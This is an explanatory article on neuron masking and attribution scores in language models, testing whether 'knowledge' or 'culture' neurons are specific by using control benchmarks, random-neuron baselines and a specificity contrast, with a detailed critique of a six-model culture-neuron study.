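# Masking neurons and measuring collateral damage: testing whether located knowledge is specific

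## What it means to locate knowledge in neurons and mask them

Neuron masking is a way to study how a language model works inside. Researchers switch off a small set of the model's internal units while it runs and see which abilities suffer. If scores on questions about world cultures drop, for example, they often conclude that the model's knowledge of cultures depends on those units. But general damage to the model would lower the same scores, so many studies also check for collateral damage by testing the masked model on tasks that have little to do with the topic. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on "culture neurons" in six models.

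### Neurons in a transformer

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules that read the vector and add something to it. The attention module brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call the feed-forward network) works on one token at a time.

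The MLP expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in it, and projects the result back to the original length. The longer vector typically has four times as many entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Those entries are the MLP's neurons. A neuron, then, is one coordinate of a hidden vector, and its activation is the number that the coordinate takes for a given token. Leaving out constant terms, the output of the module is a sum with one term per neuron:

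$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The model learns the "key" vector $k_i$ and the "value" vector $v_i$ in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. The key determines the neuron's activation $m_i$, which determines how much of the value vector goes into the output.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) gave this sum its usual interpretation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each neuron as a memory cell whose key matches a pattern in the text and whose value gives more weight to the words that tend to follow. In their illustration, one key matches phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value puts most of its weight on "while". To test this on real keys, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training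 passages that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key.

The same paper gives reason not to expect a single neuron to account for much of a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any of its individual value vectors.

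Recent models use a gated MLP, in which two learned vectors per neuron, $g_i$ and $u_i$, set the activation $m_i=f(x\cdot g_i)\,(x\cdot u_i)$. The output is still a sum of value vectors weighted by their activations, and with the usual choices of $f$, a neuron's whole term is still zero when $x\cdot g_i$ is zero.

Attention modules have neurons too. For every token, the module computes a query, a key and a value vector (distinct from the MLP's keys and values). The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou show that the module's output, like an MLP's, is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and that the weights are the coordinates of the value vectors. Zeroing a value coordinate therefore works much like zeroing a neuron in an MLP.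 Zeroing a query or key coordinate acts less directly, by removing one term from the comparison between tokens and so changing how much each token draws from the others.

### Masking a neuron, and estimating the effect without doing it

Masking, also known as ablation or knock-out, means overwriting a neuron's activation while the model runs, usually with zero, without changing the model's weights. As Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) explain in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, setting an MLP neuron to zero removes one value vector from the layer's sum. The other terms in that sum do not change, but every later layer receives a different input.

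To find the neurons that matter, researchers compute an attribution score, which estimates each neuron's contribution and can be computed for all neurons at once. Masking neurons one at a time and recording how far the probability of the correct answer falls would take too many runs. Yamamoto and colleagues, who used 12,701 questions to search for culture neurons, count about 1.13 million neurons in Gemma-3-12b-it, a mid-sized open model from Google. Masking each neuron separately for every question would take about 14 billion runs.

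The commonest score multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient. Write $P(u)$ for the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is $u$, and $a$ for the activation the neuron actually has. The effect of masking is $P(a)-P(0)$. The gradient $P'(a)$ measures how steeply the probability changes around the actual activation. A first-order Taylor expansion follows that slope in a straight line:

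$$P(u)\approx P(a)+P'(a)\,(u-a)$$

Setting $u=0$ and rearranging gives

$$P(a)-P(0)\approx a\,P'(a)$$

The right-hand side is the attribution score. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes $P'(a)$ for every neuron in a single backward pass. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used the absolute value of a similar product, with the training loss in place of $P$, to decide which units of an image classifier to delete. They dropped the remainder of the expansion, which depends on the function's curvature, largely because it required a lot of computation.

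Suppose, as a made-up example, that the probability depends on one neuron as $P(u)=1/(1+e^{-(u-1)})$, and the neuron's activation is 2. The probability is then 0.73 and the gradient 0.197, so the score is 2 × 0.197 = 0.39. Masking the neuron would lower the probability to 0.27, a loss of 0.46. The score somewhat underestimates this loss but would still place the neuron high on the list.

The estimate fails badly where the curve has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a function that rises by 0.993 between 0 and the actual input but has a slope of only 0.034 at that input. Activation times gradient would make this feature look almost irrelevant, although removing it would eliminate nearly all of the output. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the actual activation. For a single neuron, the full integral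 equals $P(a)-P(0)$ exactly.

Researchers are still studying how often this matters in real language models. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the unit, which makes the error hard to predict from the unit itself. The error can also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Both papers replace activations with those from a contrasting prompt instead of with zeros, as masking would, but the straight-line step is the same. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend using the gradient score to screen units and then intervening directly on those that rank highest.

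Each score estimates the effect of removing one neuron alone, but a masking experiment may remove thousands together. Their combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects.

### Accuracy, perplexity and data splits

Accuracy, one of the two main measures for judging a masked model, is the share of test items that the model answers correctly. It depends only on the model's final choice, so it doesn't change if masking cuts the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other option overtakes it.

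Perplexity uses the probabilities themselves. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing evenly among four words. Lower is better. Researchers often use perplexity on ordinary text as a rough gauge of general language ability; Chang and colleagues computed its change on 2,048 sequences from a general training corpus after switching neurons off.

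Researchers usually split labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust a model's weights and the validation set (or development set) to compare settings, such as how many neurons to mask. They should not use the test set until the settings are final, because a setting chosen for doing well on certain questions will tend to look better on those questions than on new ones. Chang and colleagues, who were looking for the neurons responsible for memorised passages, tuned their methods on five passages per model and tested them on the rest, which numbered 500 for each of two models. Benchmark makers sometimes keep the test answers secret, and researchers then often report their final scores on the validation set.

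Masking involves no training, but researchers still fit the choice of neurons to data. They should therefore use different questions to choose the neurons than to measure the damage.

### Three readings of a localisation claim

Chang and colleagues define localisation broadly as finding the components of a model that are responsible for a certain behaviour. The word "responsible" is loose enough to cover three claims of very different strength.

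The weakest claim is that the neurons respond to the topic, meaning they are more active, or active in a distinctive way, when the text concerns it. Recording activations is enough to establish this.

A stronger claim is that the model needs these neurons, meaning that it does worse on the topic without them. Recordings cannot show this, because a neuron may track a topic even if nothing later in the network uses its output. Testing the claim requires masking the neurons and measuring how much performance on the topic drops.

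A claim of selective need adds that the model needs the neurons only for the topic, so masking them leaves its other abilities intact. A neuron that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions on any subject would seem necessary for every topic tested that way, but it would not be selectively needed for any of them. The terms "culture neurons" and "knowledge neurons" usually suggest selective need, whether or not the experiments tested for it.

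Neurons can respond strongly to something even when the model barely needs them to handle it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined neurons said to underlie made-up answers. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier reading just nine neurons separated questions the model reliably got right from ones it reliably got wrong, with a score of 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the neurons respond differently to the two kinds of question. The evidence that the model needs them is weak, because setting all nine to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions only from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% for random neurons from the same layers.

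Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present a stronger case in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons tied to a single person or place, ranking them by how strongly and consistently each one activated across varied prompts about the same entity. This ranking tests response, and they then intervened on the top neuron. For Barack Obama in the model Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalised recall score from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The intervention had an entity-specific effect for 131 of 200 entities, though the evidence from other model families was weaker. Multiplying an activation by −3 is harsher than setting it to zero, and the controls were other entities, so the results show selectivity only between entities.

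### Knowledge neurons

Much of the modern form of these experiments comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021). The paper used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and 27,738 facts such as the one in "The capital of Ireland is __".

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" used an average of about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt, it scored BERT's MLP neurons by integrated gradients, approximating the integral in 20 steps, and kept every neuron that scored above a fifth of the maximum. Some of these neurons would be responding to wording or grammar, so the paper retained only those that appeared for a large share of the fact's prompts. It started with a share of 70% and adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. This left about four neurons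 per fact, out of nearly 37,000.

Setting those few activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The fall is relative, so a probability of 0.60 would become about 0.43, which may or may not change the answer. Zeroing neurons chosen by raw activation instead lowered the probability by only 1.5%. This supports the view that the correct answer depends on the first set of neurons, not just that they are active when the model gives it.

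The researchers measured how many neurons different facts had in common. Two facts of the same relation (two capitals, for instance) shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts of different relations shared 0.09. They checked the effect on other facts more directly when they tried to erase whole relations. They took the 20 neurons that recurred most often among a relation's facts, set the value vectors of those neurons to zero, and compared perplexity on that relation with perplexity on the others.

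| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

The large contrast between the columns is evidence of selective need. But BERT started with a perplexity of 1,450 on birthplaces, equivalent to an even choice among 1,450 words, so it had little knowledge of them to lose. Citizenship, the relation it knew best, was damaged least. Work location is the most convincing case of real knowledge loss, but it also came with the most damage elsewhere.

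The scoring method is still in use; *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to knowledge about social bias. Researchers dispute whether such neurons store facts, and *Darkness Visible* (2026) found the same neurons recurring across diverse facts. Later work also checks the effect on other knowledge more routinely. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) scores each selection method on suppressing the target knowledge and retaining the rest. The method with the best retention was weaker at suppression, which suggests that its neurons had little to do with any particular knowledge.

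Dai and colleagues ran all their checks on factual sentences with a blank to fill in. They did not test whether BERT could still recognise a paraphrase or find an answer in a passage after its knowledge neurons were masked.

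## Why a fall on the target task is not enough

Control tasks can disprove a localisation claim that the target task seems to support. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, searched five language models for the weights behind mathematical reasoning. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the activations it receives on maths problems, then set the top-ranked weights to zero. The models lost their ability to do maths, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge. The researchers then excluded every weight that also ranked high on a non-maths benchmark. Deleting the remaining set still destroyed the models' maths ability, but other scores fell only about as much as after deleting random weights, a difference that a maths test alone would not have shown.

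They used the same two benchmarks, RACE for reading and MMLU for general knowledge, both to filter the weights and to measure the damage. When RACE is the filter, only the MMLU result is an independent check, and vice versa.

### The argument step by step

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers mask a set S of 5,000 neurons that they believe hold knowledge of world cultures. The model's score on a culture quiz falls from 70% to 45%. The case for looking at other tasks runs as follows:

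1. Masking S lowers the target score.
2. If S serves the target alone, masking S leaves the control scores intact.
3. Masking S also lowers the control scores.
4. Therefore S does not serve the target alone.
5. The loss on the target may therefore be a by-product of general damage.

Step 4 follows deductively from steps 2 and 3, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. They might say that the control drop is noise, or that the control task needs some cultural knowledge after all.

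Step 5 uses "may" because it offers evidence rather than proof. S could contain 4,900 neurons that serve cultural knowledge and 100 that every task needs, and the culture score would then have fallen because both groups were masked. A fall in the control scores therefore undermines the claim of selective need, but it doesn't show that S has nothing to do with culture.

If the controls stay intact instead, S may still serve more than the target, because other things could also leave them intact. Intact controls are evidence that S is specific, and this evidence is stronger the more likely the controls were to react to general damage. Suppose a specific set and a general-purpose set seem equally likely before the test, and a specific set would leave the controls intact 95% of the time. If the controls detect general damage 80% of the time, they miss it 20% of the time, and finding them intact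 raises the probability of a specific set from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If they detect it only 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%.

### Neurons that every task needs

The simplest rival explanation is that S includes neurons that all language processing depends on. If asked what people in Iran usually drink with breakfast, the masked model might reply with meaningless symbols. It would fail the culture quiz and any other quiz too. A general language benchmark is a good way to rule this out.

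Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, raised perplexity at least tenfold in all 21 models they tested by masking between 3 and 45 neurons. The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. To choose the neurons, they added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed on average. They then masked the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

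| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of at most a few hundred thousand in these models, so Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B did worse than guessing. The loss in the last row is much smaller but still serious.

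Qin and colleagues also tested three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including science questions, coding and instruction following. Every score fell to exactly zero after masking. Random guessing should score around 10% on one of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question. But the scorer accepted only answers in a fixed wording, and the masked models were producing strings of backslashes or garbled characters. The zeros show that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

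The collapse depended on masking the neurons together. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has four critical neurons, masking any one, two or three of them left perplexity below 25, compared with 18 for the intact model. Masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. A method that scores neurons one at a time could therefore rate each one unimportant.

The paper's percentages for how rare these neurons are may be unreliable. They imply that Llama-3-8B has about 226 million neurons, but a later paper reports 1.2 million in Llama 3.1-8B, which has the same architecture. The absolute counts of masked neurons are safer to use.

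Most of the critical neurons were in the final projection of an MLP, near the start or end of the network. Many knowledge studies never mask that part. Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, looked for culture neurons in the MLP's gate and in the attention module's queries, keys and values. But *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse from masking gate neurons. With five of them masked, LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that handles both images and text, produced only end-of-sentence markers. The same five neurons had this effect for all ten object categories in the study, so a researcher who tested only one category could have mistaken them for neurons specific to it. The number of neurons needed varies greatly between models. InstructBLIP, another image-and-text model, collapsed only after at least 1,200 were masked.

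In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched more widely and added stronger controls. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, maths, coding and a multilingual task. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their module on all four prompts, then masked a growing share of them. In each of 19 models, they found a set of "keystone neurons" that reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero when masked. The sets ranged from 22 to 11,483 neurons and usually made up less than 0.2% of the model's neurons.

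The obvious objection is that masking any set of that size might do the same, or any set with unusually large weights. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 90 keystone neurons, count against both possibilities:

| Neurons masked | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (MATH500) | Multilingual (MGSM) | Coding (EvalPlus) | Perplexity (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 79.2% | 53.2% | 11.8 |
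| 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| 90 random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 54.5% | 11.8 |
| 90 with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 64.5% | 44.3% | 13.6 |
| 4,288 random | 69.8% | 40.4% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 12.3 |
| 144,064 random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

Neurons with large weights matter more than random ones, but masking 90 of them doesn't come close to disabling the model. Random masking brought all four scores to zero only when it removed about a tenth of the network.

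In the study, a model's benchmark score could collapse while its language ability largely survived. Masking the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B cut MMLU accuracy from 82.1% to zero, although guessing among the four options would score 25%, but raised perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5. The masked model could still predict ordinary text fairly well, so it had probably lost the ability to produce an answer in the form required for scoring.

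### Question format and surface words

A model that fails to give its answer in the required format can look as if it has lost the knowledge. Suppose the model still knows that Iranians usually drink tea with breakfast, but S contains the neurons that turn "tea" into the letter of the matching option. Masking S then lowers the culture score even though the knowledge remains. A general language benchmark reveals this only if it uses the same answer format, because a yes-or-no benchmark may never use those neurons.

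Ordinary attribution scores pick out some neurons that are not specific to the target task. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, searched Llama-2-7B for neurons behind multiple-choice questions in six school subjects. Some neurons scored highly across many unrelated questions. The researchers examined examples and found neurons that expressed option letters such as "A" and "B", or common words such as "and" and "the".

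The researchers then suppressed the neurons they had found for each question. They divided the average change in the probability of the correct answer by the change on questions from unrelated fields. For neurons chosen by a version of Dai and colleagues' method, the ratio was 1.0, meaning that suppression affected unrelated questions just as much. The ratio rose to 5.6 after the researchers gave less weight to neurons that recurred across questions and removed the most common ones.

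Even a loss across very different tasks may come from their shared format. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, looked for neurons behind four tasks: naming the type of an entity, identifying phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. Some neurons turned up for more than one task. The researchers intervened on 100 of these in LLaMA 2-7B, zeroing helpful neurons and doubling the activations of harmful ones, and accuracy on every task fell by 32% to 47% of its original value. Because they had converted all four tasks into questions with four lettered options, the shared neurons could serve language in general or could equally be neurons for choosing a letter.

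Yamamoto and colleagues tried to filter out format neurons before masking anything. They scored each neuron twice, once on the full culture questions and once with only the options and instructions left, and subtracted the second score from the first. A neuron that merely helps the model handle options should score about the same both times and so be excluded.

The score on the target task can also fall because masking disrupts how the model processes surface words. Suppose that S contains neurons that detect the word "Iran". With these masked, the model answers "coffee" to the breakfast question, as if the question named no country. Its knowledge about Iran is intact, but the question no longer triggers it. A general language benchmark that seldom mentions countries cannot rule this out. Ruling it out requires a control task that uses the same words but can be answered without the knowledge.

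CountryRC, which Yamamoto and colleagues built for their study, is a control of this kind. In one example, a man applies for internships in two countries and hears back from only one, and the model must say where he went. The answer is always a country named in the passage. The researchers used half of the questions to identify the top 1% of neurons, which they excluded from the culture neurons, and kept the other half for testing. With the remaining culture neurons masked, the models still answered almost all of the test questions correctly, which is good evidence that they could still read and use country names.

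Distinguishing word patterns from knowledge is harder. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that methods for editing facts in a model's MLP weights could also edit certain linguistic phenomena. It concluded that these weights may store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge. A control such as CountryRC can show that a neuron does more than recognise a name, but not whether what it stores counts as knowledge.

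### Harm from masking any neurons at all

The last rival explanation is that the score would fall whichever neurons were masked. If every neuron contributes a little to most tasks, masking any 5,000 might lower the model's culture quiz score by ten points.

A general language benchmark may not expose this damage, even though the damage is general, because the same damage lowers scores more on some tasks than on others. In the table for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking 4,288 random neurons lowered the model's score by 9.2 points in maths and 12.6 on the multilingual benchmark, but by only 1.5 on MMLU.

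The contrast is starker in Qwen3-8B. Masking just 126 random neurons lowered its maths score from 94.2% to 63.8%, while its MMLU score went from 82.1% to 82.4%. A test with MMLU as the control would have mistaken those neurons for "maths neurons". Ji and colleagues give no measure of spread for these scores, so an unlucky choice of neurons may explain part of the drop. But several other models show the same pattern, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fell from 94.6% to 58.0% in maths and only from 85.7% to 84.1% on MMLU.

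The remedy is a random-neuron baseline, which masks the same number of neurons picked at random and compares the effect. The random neurons should come from the same modules as the chosen ones, because the effect of masking can depend on the module. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, masking 1,077 random neurons in the attention keys lowered the maths score from 74.8% to 62.8%. Masking the same number in the MLP's up-projection, which supplies one of the two factors in a gated neuron's activation, raised the score slightly, to 76.4%.

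One random draw is not enough for a baseline, because the damage varies widely between draws. Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random neurons in the up-projections of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191, against 18 without masking. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a spread that large means a few draws did enormous damage while most did much less. Depending on the draw, a single-draw baseline could make the chosen neurons look either harmless or uniquely important.

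### The specificity contrast

The controls and the random baseline can be combined in a single number. Let $T$ be the score on the target benchmark and $C$ the score on a control benchmark, each measured once with random neurons masked and once with the chosen neurons masked. The extra damage from the chosen neurons is

$$D_T=T_{\text{random}}-T_{\text{chosen}}, \qquad D_C=C_{\text{random}}-C_{\text{chosen}}$$

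and the specificity contrast is $D_T-D_C$. Using random masking as the starting point, instead of the intact model, removes the harm that comes from masking any neurons at all.

Suppose that masking 5,000 random neurons leaves a model with 68% on the culture quiz and 79% on a control. Here are invented results for three chosen sets of the same size:

| Chosen set | Target score | Control score | $D_T$ | $D_C$ | Contrast |
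|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 45% | 78% | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| General-purpose | 44% | 54% | 24 | 25 | −1 |
| Inert | 67% | 79% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The control score distinguishes the two sets, but on the target score alone, the general-purpose set looks slightly more like a store of cultural knowledge than the specific set does.

Masking the inert set lowers the control score even less than masking the specific set, because it has almost no effect on the model. Any set of idle neurons would pass a test that measured only whether general language ability survived. Intact control scores are therefore evidence of specificity only if the target score also falls clearly more than it does under random masking.

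The contrast is close to zero for both the general-purpose and the inert set, although masking the first badly damages the model and masking the second hardly affects it. Researchers should therefore report $D_T$ and $D_C$ as well as the difference between them. Yamamoto and colleagues give the scores needed to calculate all three for each of their six models.

Dividing the two losses, as Chen and colleagues do with changes in probability, creates a different problem because the ratio can be large by accident when both changes are tiny. In one test where they amplified neurons instead of suppressing them, random neurons scored 2.0, while neurons chosen for high activation scored 1.1.

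Subtraction can mislead too, when the benchmarks have different chance scores. Suppose masking a set of general-purpose neurons reduces the model to guessing on everything. A culture quiz with four options falls from 68% to 25%, a loss of 43 points, while a control with two options falls from 79% to 50%, a loss of 29. The 14-point difference would count as evidence of specificity, even though the model is guessing on both. Dividing each loss by the distance between the random-masking score and the chance score corrects this, because both losses become 100% and the difference is zero.

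## The test applied to culture neurons in six language models

Yamamoto and colleagues searched six open models for what they call culture-general neurons, which support a model's understanding of cultures regardless of country. In Gemma-3-12b-it, they masked 8,087 of these neurons, about 0.7% of those they searched. Accuracy on questions about everyday life in different countries fell from 64.2% to 37.9% (guessing would score 25%). Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a general test of everyday reasoning, fell from 79.7% to 75.1%.

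In their abstract, Yamamoto and colleagues describe performance on general language benchmarks as "largely unaffected". This is roughly right for Gemma-3-12b-it but wrong for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lost about a third of its CommonsenseQA score and fell to chance on another general benchmark.

### Choosing the neurons

The search used *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge. Myung, Lee and colleagues collected 500 question templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and put them to people from 16 countries and regions, usually five from each. To make multiple-choice questions, they inserted the name of a country, took the most common answer from that country as correct, and used other countries' answers to the same question as the wrong options. The snack question therefore requires knowledge of which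 snack goes with which country, not just of what children generally eat.

BLEnD has six categories. Yamamoto and colleagues used food, work life and sport to find the neurons, and kept education, family and holidays for testing. They took at most five versions of each question, which left 10,331 items for the test.

They scored neurons by activation times gradient. A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so they computed the product at each token of a question and kept the largest. They then added up the results over all questions, giving more weight to those the model answered confidently and correctly:

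$$S_j=\sum_q P_q\,\max_i\left(a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial P_q}{\partial a_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $P_q$ is the probability of the correct answer to question $q$, and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at token $i$ of that question. The whole procedure, which they call CULNIG, has four steps:

1. Compute $S_j$ for every neuron on the BLEnD questions.
2. Delete the question from each item, compute $S_j$ again and subtract it from the first score.
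3. Keep the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons.
4. Compute $S_j$ on CountryRC, the reading task about country names, and drop every neuron that ranks in the top 1% there.

The researchers chose the percentages in step 3 after a trial on Gemma-3-12b-it. They also looked for neurons tied to single countries, using an extra filter to exclude neurons that scored highly for several.

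Neither step 2 nor step 4 would remove a neuron that helps the model recall facts of any kind. With the question deleted, the model has no fact to recall, and in CountryRC the passage contains the answer. Such a neuron could therefore score highly on BLEnD and pass both filters, and only the tests after masking could detect it.

### The benchmarks and the reason for the controls

The researchers tested the masked models on four cultural benchmarks: the held-out part of BLEnD, CulturalBench, NormAd and WorldValuesBench. CulturalBench has multiple-choice questions about 45 countries. In NormAd, the model reads a description of an everyday scene and judges whether the behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. In WorldValuesBench, the model predicts how people in a country answered a survey about their values, with partial credit for near misses.

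The controls were CommonsenseQA, QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing) and the unused half of CountryRC. The researchers wrote four versions of the instructions for every benchmark except BLEnD, since small changes in wording can alter a model's score. They also masked the same number of random neurons, using ten random seeds, and averaged the scores. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) instead compared the damage to performance on one culture's questions with the damage to performance on other cultures' questions.

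Yamamoto and colleagues explain in an appendix why they used general benchmarks. If masking reduces a model's general language ability as well as its cultural scores, they write, "we cannot conclude that the identified neurons really support the cultural mechanisms" of the model. Taken literally, this is a strict standard that most of the models they tested don't meet.

### Damage to cultural scores

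Each cell in the table below gives the score with random neurons masked, then the score with culture-general neurons masked. An asterisk marks a fall that was significant relative to random masking in the researchers' bootstrap test.

| Model | Neurons masked | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 8,087 | 63.6 → 37.9* | 77.3 → 62.0* | 57.6 → 52.0* | 64.0 → 58.5* |
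| Gemma-3-27b-it | 14,273 | 62.2 → 40.0* | 78.3 → 69.8 | 57.2 → 52.3* | 62.1 → 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 65.5 → 35.8* | 76.0 → 57.1* | 56.3 → 49.0* | 64.5 → 60.7* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,268 | 57.8 → 32.2* | 67.3 → 36.9* | 43.9 → 37.7* | 61.6 → 51.7* |
| phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.3 → 35.1* | 76.9 → 57.7* | 56.4 → 51.8 | 61.8 → 66.5 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 9,282 | 57.6 → 35.5* | 71.1 → 56.8* | 54.1 → 48.8* | 57.4 → 59.2 |
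| *Chance* | | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 49.9 |

Masking the culture neurons greatly lowers BLEnD scores in every model. Qwen3-14B fell from 66.0% to 35.8%, losing nearly half of its original score. The abstract's figure of "up to 30%" for damage to cultural benchmarks matches this drop if it means percentage points. Scores on CulturalBench also fell, although its questions come from a different source and cover more countries.

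The evidence is weaker for cultural values. Scores on WorldValuesBench fell significantly in only three models, and in phi-4 and Falcon3 they were higher after masking. The researchers conclude that the neurons support an understanding of values as well as knowledge. That may hold for some models, but the results don't establish it for all six.

The researchers also tested the models on BLEnD's short-answer questions, which offer no options, in each country's own language. Masking the culture-general neurons again did more damage than masking random ones in all six models, so they can't just be neurons for choosing a letter. But the damage was much smaller than on the multiple-choice questions. Gemma-3-12b-it scored 42.8% with culture-general neurons masked and 49.1% with random ones masked, a relative loss of 13%. On multiple choice, it had lost 66% of its score above chance. Llama's short-answer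 loss was 48%.

One possible reason for the gap is that some of the neurons help the model compare options, since the researchers chose them using English multiple-choice questions. Another is that the short-answer test accepts any answer the local annotators gave, while the multiple-choice test requires the model to tell one country's answer from its neighbours'. The researchers changed the language, the format and the grading at once, so the results can't separate these explanations.

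### Damage to the controls

For the controls, each cell gives three scores: the intact model, random neurons masked, and culture-general neurons masked.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 79.7 / 79.2 / 75.1* | 75.4 / 75.5 / 72.8 | 78.0 / 78.2 / 78.7 |
| Gemma-3-27b-it | 80.9 / 78.4 / 79.3 | 91.4 / 87.6 / 90.8 | 78.3 / 77.2 / 78.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.8 / 80.9 / 75.2* | 71.3 / 71.5 / 76.2 | 79.9 / 79.6 / 78.7* |
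| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7 / 72.8 / 52.0* | 64.4 / 55.8 / 48.6 | 73.9 / 70.5 / 69.4 |
| phi-4 | 80.4 / 78.9 / 70.6* | 89.2 / 87.0 / 85.8 | 78.6 / 76.0 / 77.0 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 79.7 / 78.9 / 71.9* | 74.6 / 74.2 / 70.3 | 78.6 / 78.6 / 78.4 |
| *Chance* | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

"Largely unaffected" is accurate for MRPC, where no model lost more than about a point relative to random masking, but not for CommonsenseQA. The CommonsenseQA loss was significant in five of the six models and ranged from 4 points in Gemma-3-12b-it to 21 in Llama. Only Gemma-3-27b-it was little affected on all three controls.

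In the body of the paper, Yamamoto and colleagues write that the impact on general benchmarks "is smaller" than on cultural ones. This is true in every model when CommonsenseQA is compared with BLEnD. On their conference poster, they call the impact on general benchmarks "negligible" and print the scores for Gemma-3-12b-it beside that claim.

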